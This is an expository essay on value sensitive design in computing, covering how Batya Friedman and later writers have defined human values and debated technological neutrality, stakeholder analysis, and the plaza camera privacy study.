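# Human values in the design of computer systems: welfare, justice and personal preferences

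## What "human values" means in system design

Value sensitive design is an approach to building technology in which designers consider human values throughout a project. It emerged in the United States in the 1990s, as personal computers and the World Wide Web brought computing from universities and large companies into ordinary homes. The computer scientist Batya Friedman, who founded the approach, had particular values in mind, and much of the later argument is about her view of which values count.

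In 1997 Friedman edited *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, a collection of seventeen chapters by researchers and system designers. She granted in her introduction that any human activity reflects values in some sense. Her own examples were that she drank tea instead of soda and had recently gone to a Cézanne exhibition instead of a ball game. She set these personal values aside and wrote that the volume was "principally concerned with values that deal with human welfare and justice". Friedman and Hendry reprint the passage in *Value Sensitive Design* (2019) and build their own account of values on it.

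Welfare here means how well a person's life goes, including physical, material and psychological well-being. Justice means the fair treatment of people, including how they share benefits, burdens and rights. A designer who misjudges a user's personal preferences can add a setting to the next version, but misjudging welfare or justice may harm someone who has no setting to change and may never use the system.

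### Moral, conventional and personal judgements

Friedman took the psychology behind the distinction from Elliot Turiel, with whom she had trained at Berkeley. Turiel divides social knowledge into three domains according to the reasons people give for their judgements. In the moral domain, people say what others ought to do and appeal to fairness, rights or welfare. Conventional judgements concern shared practices that keep social life running smoothly, and personal judgements concern what people consider their own business. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel's evidence came from children, who respond very differently to one child hitting another and to a child wearing pyjamas to school.

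Loan software that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames raises a moral question because it treats them unfairly. *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics* (Brey, 2009) gives this case as an example of bias. The chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) gives examples of convention and personal preference. Standardising protocols is a matter of convention, since a different protocol might have served as well if everyone had adopted it. The choice of colours in a graphical interface is a matter of the user's personal preference.

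Friedman preferred the term "human values" to "moral values", the obvious name for a focus on welfare and justice, because she wanted one broad enough for cases in which "personal and conventional values can become morally implicated". Most people in Western societies, she observed, think that wearing a bathrobe is a personal choice. But if someone wears one to a dignitary's funeral, many people will see a breach of convention and also a moral wrong, since the dress shows disrespect.

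Screen colour is also a matter of taste for most users, but it can become a question of safety and of fair access to work. If a control panel distinguishes a fault from normal running only by red and green, an operator who cannot tell the two colours apart may miss the fault. The broader word is therefore less convenient for designers, who cannot sort a list of wishes into values and tastes at the start of a project and then discard the tastes, because the sorting depends on who will use the system and where.

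### How the definition changed

Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn first tried to make the idea concrete by listing examples. In 2003 they discussed twelve values "with ethical import", including privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and freedom from bias. Values received little attention or money in design work at the time, and they hoped that naming some would give designers grounds to ask for both.

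Three years later, Friedman and colleagues gave a general definition of a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples were "both lofty and mundane": children, friendship, education, clean air and morning tea. The definition now included the kind of preference that Friedman had used in 1997 to illustrate what she was excluding.

The change allowed the term to cover concerns that people hold strongly but would not call matters of justice. UrbanSim, a program Friedman's colleagues were developing to simulate how a city might grow over twenty years or more, shows why this helped. The people with a stake in a city's plans cared about walkable streets, freight traffic, short commutes, property rights and space for business. Under the 1997 wording, the team would have had to argue that each of these was a matter of welfare or justice before counting it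 as a human value.

The new wording no longer ranks values by importance, and it covers tea as well as clean air. Friedman and colleagues asked whether a moral value such as a right to privacy should outweigh, or even trump, an aesthetic preference, and left the answer to each project team's analysis. They also kept the earlier list, added courtesy as a thirteenth entry, and offered it as a prompt for designers rather than a complete inventory. Human welfare comes first on the list. Justice has no entry of its own and is covered mainly by freedom from bias. The UrbanSim team could not work with the broad definition alone, so it committed in advance to fairness, accountability and democracy, and treated all other values as ones that some residents held and others did not.

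Friedman and Hendry restored the emphasis on ethics in 2019. Their working definition of human values is "what is important to people in their lives", "with a focus on ethics ...". A preference for tea can still count as a value under this definition, but it no longer has equal standing with ethical concerns. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a paper on artificial intelligence from outside their field, adopts the same working definition. In one respect the definition is vaguer than the 1997 sentence, which named "welfare and justice" as the things to look for, because designers must now work out what ethics covers.

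Some moral philosophers find this definition too vague because it does not settle which values are worth serving, while researchers who work closely with particular communities suspect that it assumes too much agreement among cultures. Friedman and Hendry call both complaints understandable, but answer that moral philosophers will not resolve their disputes soon, so a project team should bring its own ethical framework. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, applied the ethics of care to robots in health care. This is a reasonable way to get work done, but it means that two teams could design the same system under different frameworks, reach different values, and both claim to have followed the method.

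The phrase "important to people" raises a harder problem. In a short entry for a collection of design patterns, also titled *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman maintains that values such as dignity and human rights have moral standing whether or not a given group upholds them. A group's belief in slavery does not make slavery acceptable. If so, a value cannot be just whatever people consider important. Brey asks what a designer should do when the people affected by a system hold values that conflict with the supposedly universal ones the designer brings. He notes that in practice at least one affected party will often have an interest in the moral value at stake, but adds that this is good luck and not a principle.

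Friedman and colleagues say that people everywhere hold certain values, though cultures express them differently. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, keep some forms of privacy by convention, without the separate rooms that most Western households rely on. The more abstractly a researcher describes a value, the more agreement there will be. Friedman and colleagues present this as a finding of psychology and anthropology, not philosophy. It cannot close the gap that Brey points to, because even if everyone valued privacy, that would not show that they were right to.

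### Usability and the three kinds of investigation

In the 1990s, specialists in user interfaces already judged systems by their usability, meaning whether people find a system easy to learn and use, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can recover from errors. Friedman and colleagues borrow an example from one such specialist, Jakob Nielsen, to show why usability is not enough. In the example, a program screens unemployment benefit claims for fraud by asking each applicant many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. Even if applicants found every question clear and every screen easy to use, some would still object to the program as an invasion of privacy. Further usability tests would probably miss this objection, since they measure how easily applicants can answer the questions, not whether the agency should ask them.

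Practitioners of value sensitive design combine three kinds of work to catch what usability testing misses. In conceptual investigations, the team analyzes whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In empirical investigations, researchers study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In technical investigations, they examine how an existing technology helps or hinders a value, or build one that serves it better. A team may begin with any of the three and usually goes back and forth among them.

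An early project on web browsers used all three. Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, and companies can use them to track people. Starting in 1999, Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others asked what informed consent to cookies would require. Their conceptual work identified five conditions. The site must disclose benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and have a clear chance to accept or decline. The team then checked how well two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, met these conditions over five years of development. Users had gained more control over cookies, but a newly installed browser in 1999 still accepted every cookie without telling the user, as it had in 1995.

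The team next modified the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Evaluations revealed a condition that the conceptual analysis had missed, which the team called minimal distraction. People who face too many requests for consent stop noticing them, or accept and decline without thinking. Early versions had supported consent at the expense of usability. High usability does not guarantee that a system respects people's values, as Nielsen's fraud program showed, but low usability can defeat a value the designers meant to serve, because someone who clicks "accept" just to get rid of a message has not given informed consent.

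### Whether technology is neutral

All this work presupposes that a designer's choices affect values. Friedman and colleagues defend a middle position, which they call interactional. A technology's designed features make some values easier to serve and others harder, but what happens in use depends on the users' goals. A screwdriver is good for turning screws, can serve as a poker or a weeding tool, and makes a poor ladle. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability within an organisation but makes privacy difficult. Colleagues could agree not to look at one another's entries, but the design would make that agreement harder to keep.

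Many people hold that technology is neutral and that only its uses are good or bad. Heyndels notes in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) that they usually take this for granted, and that developers can use it to evade responsibility for what their products do. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, however, argued for this view at length in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014).

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in two steps. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts, but they cannot. Pitt tests this on a set of low bridges on Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses and the Black passengers who depended on them. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt argues that even if it is true, readers could not find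 the racism in the drawings. The drawings give the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in them marks the first as a human value and the second as mere engineering. Pitt also asks whose value an object would contain, since a university's football stadium may mean prestige to the president and a step towards a professional career to a player.

Brey looks for values in an artefact's consequences. He concedes that a hammer can drive nails, flatten dough or kill, and that these uses share no single effect. But an artefact may have consequences that recur across its central uses, meaning the common and accepted uses that explain why people go on making it. A petrol car can serve as a museum piece, a barricade or a shelter from rain, but in nearly all its other uses it burns fuel, emits pollutants and moves at least one person at speed. These are strong tendencies rather than necessities,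 since an owner might fit a device that captures the exhaust. When such a tendency promotes or harms a value, Brey calls the value or disvalue embedded. For example, software that contains spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, whatever its users intend.

On this account, the dispute with Pitt is partly about words. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), Pitt is virtually alone in reading the neutrality thesis literally, as a denial that values are physically in things, and his opponents do not claim that they are. Critics of neutrality must show that the design itself gives good reason to expect effects in line with a value, as the design of spyware does in Brey's example.

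Miller answers Pitt with the example of city benches that have high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. Most passers-by never notice this purpose, so a value can be present where few people see it. He proposes identifying a value by checking that the artefact performs a function that carries it, that certain physical features are necessary for that function, and that those features have no other reasonable justification. Heyndels thinks Miller's objections fail and traces Pitt's error to the vocabulary Pitt uses. Describing a bridge only as stone of a certain height leaves out its values, but it also leaves out what makes it a bridge, which is that people made it for a purpose. Researchers can establish purposes and functions by ordinary inquiry, as they do in biology and the social sciences.

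Brey's version is more useful to designers because it does not depend on discovering what anyone intended, and harm is often unintended. But it works less well for some products. Brey himself says that built-in consequences are easier to attribute to devices that act on their own and to things with a fixed context of use. The benefit-fraud program has one job in one kind of office, whereas a laptop has so many uses that few effects on values recur in all of them. A machine's effects can also change with its setting. A cash machine that relies on written instructions works well enough in most places, but in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read, it shuts them out.

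## The edited collections that set out the idea

Friedman's 1997 volume covers which values designers build into their systems, and whose values those are. It also covers the basis on which one value should override another in a database or an algorithm when people disagree about privacy or property, and how designers can act on any of this when their employer expects them to bring in revenue.

Roughly half of the seventeen chapters were new, and the rest were reprints of influential recent articles. The first part has seven chapters on concepts such as bias, accountability and disability. The second part has six chapters on whether people respond to computers as they do to other people, and whether designers should exploit that tendency. The third part has four cases from practice. The volume's strengths are its cases and one long debate. It does not give designers a procedure to follow.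 In the 1990s "value sensitive design" was a loose label for mostly unconnected projects, and Friedman and Kahn set out the three kinds of investigation only some years later.

### A switch and its price

John Tang's chapter, "Eliminating a Hardware Switch: Weighing Economics and Values in a Design Decision", takes up the question about revenue through a simple case, a manufacturer's decision to drop the on/off switch for a workstation's microphone. Friedman and colleagues later listed the chapter among work on privacy. A physical switch lets a person cut off the sound without trusting the software, and a visitor to the office can see that the microphone is off. But a switch adds to the cost of every machine, and the privacy it protects doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

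Designers who see such a problem may be unable to fix it. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) describes a technology worker, Francine, who raised a potential harm at work and found that nothing really changed. The paper argues that ethics tools for individual workers are not enough in large companies, because those workers often do not make the decisions, and the people who do often have financial reasons to decide otherwise. The same limit applies to every collection addressed to designers, including the 1997 volume.

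### Suchman and Winograd on The Coordinator

The quarrel concerned The Coordinator, an office message system that the computer scientist Terry Winograd designed with Fernando Flores. They based it on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of doing things, such as requesting or promising. Before sending a message, the user chose the kind of act from a short menu, wrote the content, and linked the message to earlier and expected acts. The program tracked the resulting commitments and warned of possible breakdowns. Winograd and Flores believed that people at work are mostly unaware of the commitments they make and would communicate better if they had to spell them out.

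Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought the Coordinator would discipline workers. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she began with studies of recorded conversation, which show that a speaker's meaning takes shape partly through the listener's responses. A label that the sender picks from a menu cannot capture this. She then drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of young car enthusiasts, whom adults classed as "teenagers" but who called themselves "hotrodders", a category whose rules they could set and enforce. Suchman inferred that people who impose categories on others gain some control over them. The Coordinator's designers chose its categories, and the system also left a record that members of an organisation could use to call one another to account.

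She also found a contradiction in the designers' claims. They promised relief from a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but reported the most success where users were already fairly confident of their position and power. She argued that a system that works best under those conditions reproduces an existing order. She had less evidence about daily use. In the field reports she cited, people took up some features and ignored others, which suggests that workers escaped at least part of the discipline she feared.

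Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather's shop. His grandfather paid for goods out of his pocket and put the takings back into it, which worked well enough with one or two employees. As the business grew, both he and the tax authorities needed systematic records. A firm with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers could not function if everyone invented their own bookkeeping. Winograd argued that shared categories for requests and promises similarly allow cooperation between people who rarely or never meet.

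Winograd also conceded that the software had done much better at managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than at organising researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. People tended to welcome explicit structure if their work already ran on paper forms, but were more likely to resent it if their work had run on informal email. He agreed that designers need the participation of the people whose work they represent, and that no representation captures everything that matters to those people. These concessions are the most useful part of the exchange for a designer, who can ask before building anything whether the work is already regular and whether the people who do it helped draw up the categories.

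The bookkeeping comparison leaves open who should choose the categories. Suchman (1995) made this her main point in *Speech Acts and Voices*, her reply to Winograd and twelve commentaries. She objected to some people imposing categories on others to improve them, and to designers presenting managers' concerns as everybody's, but not to categories as such. Even if a system coordinates work effectively, somebody has decided what counts as effective. She remained undecided on the question in her original title and could not say how far categories have politics of their own and how far people merely put them to political use. Much the same question divides Pitt from his critics.

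One of the twelve commentaries, by Thomas Malone of MIT, is also in the 1997 volume. Suchman assured him that she did not mean to make "manager" a demonic category, or a heroic one. Malone (1994), in *Commentary on Suchman article and Winograd response*, discussed systems that users can tailor, and drew on his own experiments. Malone, Lai and Fry (1992), in *Experiments with Oval*, had found that users could rebuild most of The Coordinator's functions by combining and modifying four kinds of building block. An earlier paper of his, *Semi-Structured Messages are Surprisingly Useful for Computer-Supported Coordination*, discussed how a community might develop its own set of message types. Tools like these would meet much of Suchman's complaint if employers let workers use them freely, but not if management fixes the templates.

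### Social impact statements

Ben Shneiderman and Anne Rose, of the University of Maryland, wanted to give people outside the design team a formal say. In *Social Impact Statements* (1995), they proposed a document modelled on the environmental impact statement. The design team would describe a system's likely effects early enough to influence its requirements, schedule and budget, and the document would be short enough for users to follow. A review panel would hold public hearings and request changes. Once the panel had approved the statement, it would normally enforce it, and an organisation that departed from the statement would face some recognised penalty. The scheme was meant for government agencies and regulated industries, while other private companies could choose whether to take part.

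The statement would list the people affected and the benefits each group could expect. It would also list the drawbacks, such as layoffs, threats to privacy and possible biases, and explain how the organisation would make decisions and measure success. It would have to address some matters of principle too, including how to weigh individual rights against benefits to society.

Shneiderman and Rose illustrated this with a case-records system they were helping to redesign for the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice. About 600 workers used the old system to process 50,000 referrals a year. The redesign raised questions of welfare and justice. Should case workers know that a young person is HIV positive, or only the medical staff? Should the victim of an attack know? If a court finds someone not guilty, should the case stay on the record? If police forces sent referrals electronically, what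 would happen to the clerks who typed them in?

The Maryland case falls well short of the scheme it illustrates. Shneiderman and Rose suggest that state legislative bodies review the designs of state agencies, but here the department's own executives would review, accept and enforce them. Shneiderman and Rose list the youths, their families and victims among those affected, yet their plans for participation cover only the system's users, who would fill in questionnaires, give interviews and have a representative for each type of job. Two employees had impaired vision or motor coordination, and the team would look into other input devices for them "time permitting". The department funded the work, and Shneiderman and Rose wrote before it had chosen a contractor. They had surveyed 332 employees about the old system as a benchmark, but had no new system to compare it with. The case therefore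 supports the questions as an aid to planning, but cannot show that asking them produced a fairer system.

The idea lasted mainly in teaching. According to *A History of Social Impact Analysis*, Shneiderman first proposed the statements in a 1990 address, and within a few years they had become an exercise for students of systems design and computer ethics. *Managing Design Processes* (2016), a chapter in a textbook on interface design, still advises writing a statement early in a project. Public agencies seem to have been slower to change. Data & Society's *Gear Shift* (2025) urges them to announce technology projects early and to be more open about how they make decisions and fund projects, which suggests that hearings like Shneiderman and Rose's have not become routine.

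### Privacy on intelligent roads

*Social Choice about Privacy* (Agre and Mailloux, 1997) examined "intelligent vehicle-highway systems", which no single agency or company controlled. Coalitions of companies, governments and research institutions were designing them in several countries to collect tolls, help regulate commercial vehicles, inform drivers about traffic and perhaps one day drive the cars. Agre and Harbs (1994), in an article with the same title, warned that some proposed designs would gather vast amounts of data on where individuals travelled. Florida's E-Pass toll system already sent subscribers a monthly statement with the time, date and place of every toll.

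To choose well among such designs, a society has to consider what an authoritarian government might one day do with them. Agre and Harbs observed that people reason badly about this and tend to imagine utopias or nightmares. They proposed looking at particular institutions, including the computer design profession, standards bodies, marketing organisations, the legal system and government agencies, and asking how each might interact with the technology.

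The approach draws attention to promises that an institution may not keep. For example, the industry body ITS America adopted privacy principles that discouraged states from taking advantage of travel data, but it also foresaw in them that states might pass laws making the data available, so a driver's privacy would depend on future legislatures. A design that never records who is driving removes much of that risk, and it was technically possible. The writer Howard Rheingold quotes Agre as saying that encryption could give drivers the conveniences without compromising their privacy.

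As with Tang's switch, designers of electronic road charges knew of a way to protect privacy, but the decision to use it was political and lay largely with others. Agre (1995), in *Resistance to intelligent traffic*, reported growing opposition to these charges around the world, and pointed to a panel of fourteen lay people convened by the Danish Board of Technology. Agre thought one possible outcome was real public involvement, which might lead to better technology such as anonymous payment by digital cash. That would depend on whether people were well informed and made their concerns heard.

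### From computing to engineering and institutions

Philosophers edited the main collections that followed. *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy* (2008), edited by Jeroen van den Hoven and John Weckert, is still about computing but approaches it mostly through ethical theory. The chapter closest to Friedman's work is by Mary Flanagan, Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum. They describe technical, philosophical and empirical modes of inquiry that closely resemble the three investigations of value sensitive design, perhaps because Nissenbaum and Friedman had worked together in the 1990s. But Friedman had distinguished welfare and justice from personal tastes, whereas Flanagan and her co-authors mainly distinguish social, moral and political values from instrumental ones such as efficiency and reliability. Designers in industry may find the second distinction closer to their own problems.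 For example, the manufacturer in Tang's chapter gave up a privacy protection to save money, a decision that didn't involve personal taste.

The *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design* (2015), which van den Hoven edited with Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel, moves furthest from computing, with application domains that include architecture, water management, agricultural biotechnology and nuclear technology. Its account of value sensitive design repeats the broad 2006 definition of a value and notes that the accompanying list of ethically important values narrows it only in part. The handbook still separates values from preferences, but mostly through its choice of subjects, giving chapters to privacy, safety, sustainability and trust but not to matters of taste. A designer can look up either a value or a field in it.

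In *Designing in Ethics* (2017), van den Hoven, Seumas Miller and Thomas Pogge extend the idea of design beyond devices to institutions, with cases from health care, the media and security. They treat design as a way to resolve moral problems. This approach excludes mere preferences, but it gives little help to a team unsure whether a user's complaint is a moral one.

Engineering textbooks now include these ideas. *Designing for Values*, a chapter in an engineering ethics textbook, explains that anyone affected by a technology is a stakeholder and introduces value hierarchies for turning abstract values into design requirements.

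## Finding who is affected and what matters to them

In Maryland, Shneiderman and Rose arranged to consult only some of the people they had listed as affected. Practitioners of value sensitive design try to avoid this by identifying two groups at the start: direct stakeholders, the people and organisations that use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, the people who are affected by the system but do not use it. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of computerised medical records, which were often designed with insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind and with too little attention to patients' privacy.

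### From a list of people to a list of values

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) sets out an order of work in which the team first states the values the project itself is committed to. The team then lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, writes down how each group might benefit or be harmed, and names the value that each benefit or harm relates to. Team members usually draft the list of stakeholders themselves and then correct it by talking to people.

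Nielsen's benefit-fraud program illustrates these steps. The officials who read its reports and the claimants who answer its questions are direct stakeholders. If a claimant has to state a partner's income, the partner is an indirect stakeholder. The partner may be harmed because the agency holds information the partner never agreed to give, which is a matter of privacy and informed consent. The program might also flag an honest claim and delay money the claimant needs for rent, which is a matter of welfare. If it wrongly flags some groups more often than others, it is also a matter of justice.

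Some benefits and harms involve several values. For example, a robot may give its owner companionship, which is good for psychological welfare. Friedman and colleagues note that this companionship also raises questions about accountability, identity and whether the robot itself deserves moral consideration.

One person can also belong to several groups. An urban planner who uses UrbanSim to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder, and she is also an indirect one if she lives in the region the plans will change. Researchers studying a phone application for monitoring teenagers used these double roles by asking participants to think first as the parent of a teenager who had the application, and then as a parent whose child was friends with such a teenager.

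A list of indirect stakeholders could grow indefinitely, since most technologies have some effect on almost everyone, including future generations. Friedman and colleagues advise teams to list as many groups as they can, then give priority to groups that the system affects strongly, particularly if a moral issue is involved, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. The team should explain why it includes or leaves out a group. One stakeholder analysis, for a phone application for bus passengers, identified the bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders.

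The rule depends on the team's estimate of how strongly a system affects people the team may not have met. If nobody on the team has thought of a particular harm, the group that suffers it will be ranked too low. It helps if the team writes down its reasons, because outsiders can then dispute them.

Some stakeholders, such as young children or people with advanced dementia, cannot take part in interviews or workshops. Friedman and colleagues recommend that representatives from the affected group speak for them, or advocates if that is impossible. Others could speak but have reason to keep quiet. An assembly-line worker may have no control over a new system and may fear the consequences of criticising it, so the team has to find a way for the worker to contribute with as little risk as possible. If the project has openly committed to a value such as fairness, the team can cite that commitment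 when it asks to include less powerful people.

*Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, describes a related proposal by Noëmi Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer that technical teams include a "values advocate" to identify the values at stake and deliberately build them into the design. But advocates may misjudge the people they speak for, and an employer can ignore advocates and workers alike. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) puts accounting for power first among the problems that still need sustained work.

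### The plaza and the office display

*The Watcher and the Watched* began as a study of users. Friedman, Kahn and their colleagues wanted to know whether a large screen could give people in windowless offices some of the psychological benefits of a real view. They mounted a high-definition camera on top of a university building overlooking a plaza with a fountain. In an office about 4.5 metres below, they covered the window with a 50-inch screen that showed almost the same view live. They had people work for two hours in a room with the screen, the real window or a curtained wall, and compared their recovery from mild stress, eye movements, mood and task performance.

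Those measurements did not cover the people crossing the plaza, who now appeared on the screen. The team considered them the most obvious indirect stakeholders and ran two more studies about them.

For the first, researchers at a card table in the plaza gave a short paper survey to 750 people. It explained that a camera was showing the fountain area live in someone's office, and that faces and gestures were recognisable. To avoid prompting people to think about privacy, the survey first asked whether they were surprised and how they felt, with a choice of positive, neutral and negative words. It then asked whether the display violated their privacy. Finally, it described seven places where the image might appear, from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world, and asked whether each was all right.

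Most people were not much troubled. On the opening question, 85 per cent chose at least one neutral word such as "curious", and 28 per cent chose at least one negative word. Only 22 per cent thought the display violated their privacy, though 72 per cent of that group wanted a law against it. About a quarter of those surveyed objected to the image appearing in an office in the building, but nearly half objected to it appearing in an apartment half a mile away. Forty-five per cent accepted the image in all seven places, 16 per cent in none, and the rest in some.

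Among people whose answers varied, 80 per cent objected to viewers in a single nearby apartment, but only 66 per cent objected to viewers in thousands of homes in the same city. This was unexpected, because earlier research had suggested that people judge a harm more severely as its scale grows. Drawing on later interviews, the researchers attribute the difference to the chance that a large audience would include someone who could help in an emergency. One interviewee was less bothered by a viewer in Tokyo than by one nearby, because the viewer in Tokyo could not come to the plaza. Designers who assumed that more viewers meant more harm would have misunderstood what these people feared.

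Women were more likely than men to object to all seven places. For example, 59 per cent of women and 37 per cent of men objected to the nearby apartment. Women were also more likely to call the display a violation of privacy (27 per cent of women and 17 per cent of men).

For the second study, the researchers interviewed 120 people for about twenty minutes each. Thirty were passers-by in the plaza, and thirty sat in the office watching the screen. The remaining sixty sat in the same office with either the real window or a closed curtain, and imagined having the screen. Each group had equal numbers of men and women. The table uses figures from Friedman and colleagues to show what percentage of the people watching the actual screen, and what percentage of the passers-by, said that a given use was "not all right".

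| Use of the live image | Men watching | Men watched | Women watching | Women watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Apartment half a mile away | 0 | 21 | 53 | 47 |
| Thousands of local homes | 7 | 27 | 47 | 50 |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| Recording the image | 53 | 60 | 79 | 93 |

Men at the screen objected to almost nothing except recording, while men in the plaza objected significantly more often. Women gave much the same answers in both places. The researchers suggest that women feel more vulnerable in public, for instance to stalking, and carry that concern into other roles. The interviews were not designed to test this explanation.

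A study of users alone would have missed some or all of the privacy problem, depending on what it measured and which users it asked. The original experiment measured stress and mood, so it would not have detected the problem. If the team had asked only male users about privacy, it would have concluded that the display was almost uncontroversial. Although 23 per cent of them agreed, when asked directly, that the display violated privacy, none said that it was wrong to have it in the office. Female users would have given some warning, because about half of them objected to showing the image in homes.

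The men who only imagined having the screen objected about as often as the men in the plaza. A company that surveyed future users before installing such a screen might therefore overestimate how concerned they would be once they had it.

The researchers also asked for reasons and sorted them into ten categories. People who accepted a use mostly said that they liked or did not mind it, that the screen worked like something familiar such as a window, or that a plaza is a public place. Objectors cited informed consent most often, in 38 per cent of their answers, and often cited privacy and welfare too. The groups were too small for statistical tests on the reasons, so these figures are only indicative.

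The study was also limited to one American campus, and nine in ten interviewees were aged 18 to 25. Interviewers asked about privacy and not, for example, about whether a camera might make the plaza safer. Friedman and colleagues accept that their figures may therefore overstate concern, though the difference between men and women stands because both answered the same questions.

### Ready-made lists and local discovery

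The plaza team knew in advance that privacy would be a central value. Other teams have to find out which values matter, and they can start from a published list, such as the thirteen values in the 2006 chapter, or from the people concerned. According to Friedman and colleagues, a list gives newcomers somewhere to begin and helps them justify the work to employers who are not used to discussing values. But every list is incomplete, and a team may treat the values on it as more important than others just because they are listed.

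In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche turned the second point into a criticism of the whole approach. They argued that classifying values in advance influences what researchers look for, and that doing the conceptual work before the fieldwork makes this worse. They wanted teams to learn how people express values in their own lives before settling on any. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* (2020) raises the same worry about a vaccine programme, where a team had chosen respect and accountability as its central values. It warns that separating conceptual from empirical work may suggest that a team can define the key values before it understands local needs and practices.

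Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system must do, have added a more practical objection. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, point out that people often hold values they have never put into words, and that these values depend on the situation and change over time. A fixed list can also give designers false confidence. For example, they may think a system is fair because it meets a formal measure of fairness, even if the people it affects disagree.

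Researchers have used several methods to learn what matters to the people in a particular setting. One team asked homeless young people to write short stories in which a mobile phone affected their safety, and to mark on a map where they felt safe or unsafe. Another team showed patients with implanted heart devices rough models of ways to keep hackers out, including a bracelet and a tattoo that carried the device's password. Even patients who had never thought about the security of a pacemaker could say at once whether they would wear the password on their skin. A researcher who studied two ecovillages over a longer period found that using email conflicted with the residents' commitment to equal access to information, because some had little money or technical skill.

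These methods take longer than reading a list, and people may not mention a harm they have never heard of. Browser users in 1999, for example, could hardly have raised concerns about cookies they did not know were on their computers. It makes sense to let people talk freely first and then use a list to check for gaps. The plaza researchers developed their ten categories in a similar way. They started with ideas from philosophy and earlier studies, revised them while reading half of the interviews, and then applied the revised categories to all of the interviews. Property, a standard entry on lists of values, played almost no part in people's reasons.

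The dispute over lists is partly about whether any values are universal. In 2012, Borning, a co-author of the 2006 chapter, and Michael Muller argued that proponents had claimed too much. They called for a more modest position on universal values, for lists to be presented with their context, and for researchers to disclose their own backgrounds. For example, members of the Voices from the Rwanda Tribunal project, which works with interviews about the genocide, stated that the work had begun at universities in the United States and Canada, that Rwandan counsellors and interpreters had joined them, and that the project was independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. Readers can then judge whose view of healing or justice might have influenced the design.

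Defenders reply that people share values in the abstract but differ over them in practice, as in the Inuit example. The plaza interviews give this some support, though they covered only one campus. Every passer-by interviewed considered a handwritten diary private, and 93 per cent considered the same diary public once it was online. They were almost evenly divided about a whispered conversation in an outdoor café. Men and women gave much the same answers to these three questions but disagreed about the camera, so people can evidently share an idea of privacy and still disagree about a particular system.

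However, the disagreement is the harder part for a designer. A team can know that everyone values privacy in some form and still not know whether to install the camera. The reply therefore supports using a general vocabulary, but the critics are right that the team still has to learn what each value means to the people affected.

### Whether collecting values amounts to ethics

Other critics think that designers impose too little. A team that interviews stakeholders and then builds what they say they care about may only have collected preferences. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) report and accept this criticism in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. They argue that because value sensitive design is not committed to an ethical theory, its users have no method for telling genuine moral values from what stakeholders happen to want. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into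 Digital Technology Design* (2026), which concerns technology for older adults, makes the same criticism.

Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, divides the problem into three parts, drawing partly on earlier work by Manders-Huits. Practitioners may hide their own influence on the result and so claim moral authority they have not earned. They may treat what stakeholders value as what stakeholders ought to value. When values conflict, practitioners cannot justify choosing one over another.

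Inferring what people ought to value from what they do value is a form of what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. Friedman and colleagues warned against it in 2006, writing that facts do not logically entail values. But a team also needs a method for avoiding it, as the plaza figures show. A team that only counted opinions about the screen in the office would have kept it, because about three-quarters of the passers-by accepted it, as did all the men who used it. To give the objectors more weight, the team would need an ethical argument that a survey cannot supply, such as that filming people for someone else's enjoyment requires their consent, or that a risk of stalking matters more than a pleasant view.

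Critics disagree about what should fill the gap. Jacobs and Huldtgren want a mid-level ethical theory, with principles that are definite enough to apply to a design but don't require the team to settle the deepest disputes in moral philosophy. Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn would stop treating values as the basic unit and turn to virtue ethics, which is concerned with good character and good practice. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* proposes that teams first identify which of the values at stake are moral. It treats moral values as overriding others, and matters such as cost and user satisfaction only as factors in a trade-off. This distinction is hard to maintain in public health, because a cheaper vaccine programme can reach more children.

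According to *What is Design for Values?*, the Dutch institute Delft Design for Values wants products to be both socially accepted and morally acceptable, so it examines stakeholders' values critically before relying on them. This describes good practice better than either collecting wishes or applying a list, but whoever examines the values still needs a standard to judge them by. Friedman and Hendry leave each team to supply its own. According to *Ethics and Values in Design*, some critics of their approach also don't recommend a particular ethical theory and assume that designers can choose one.

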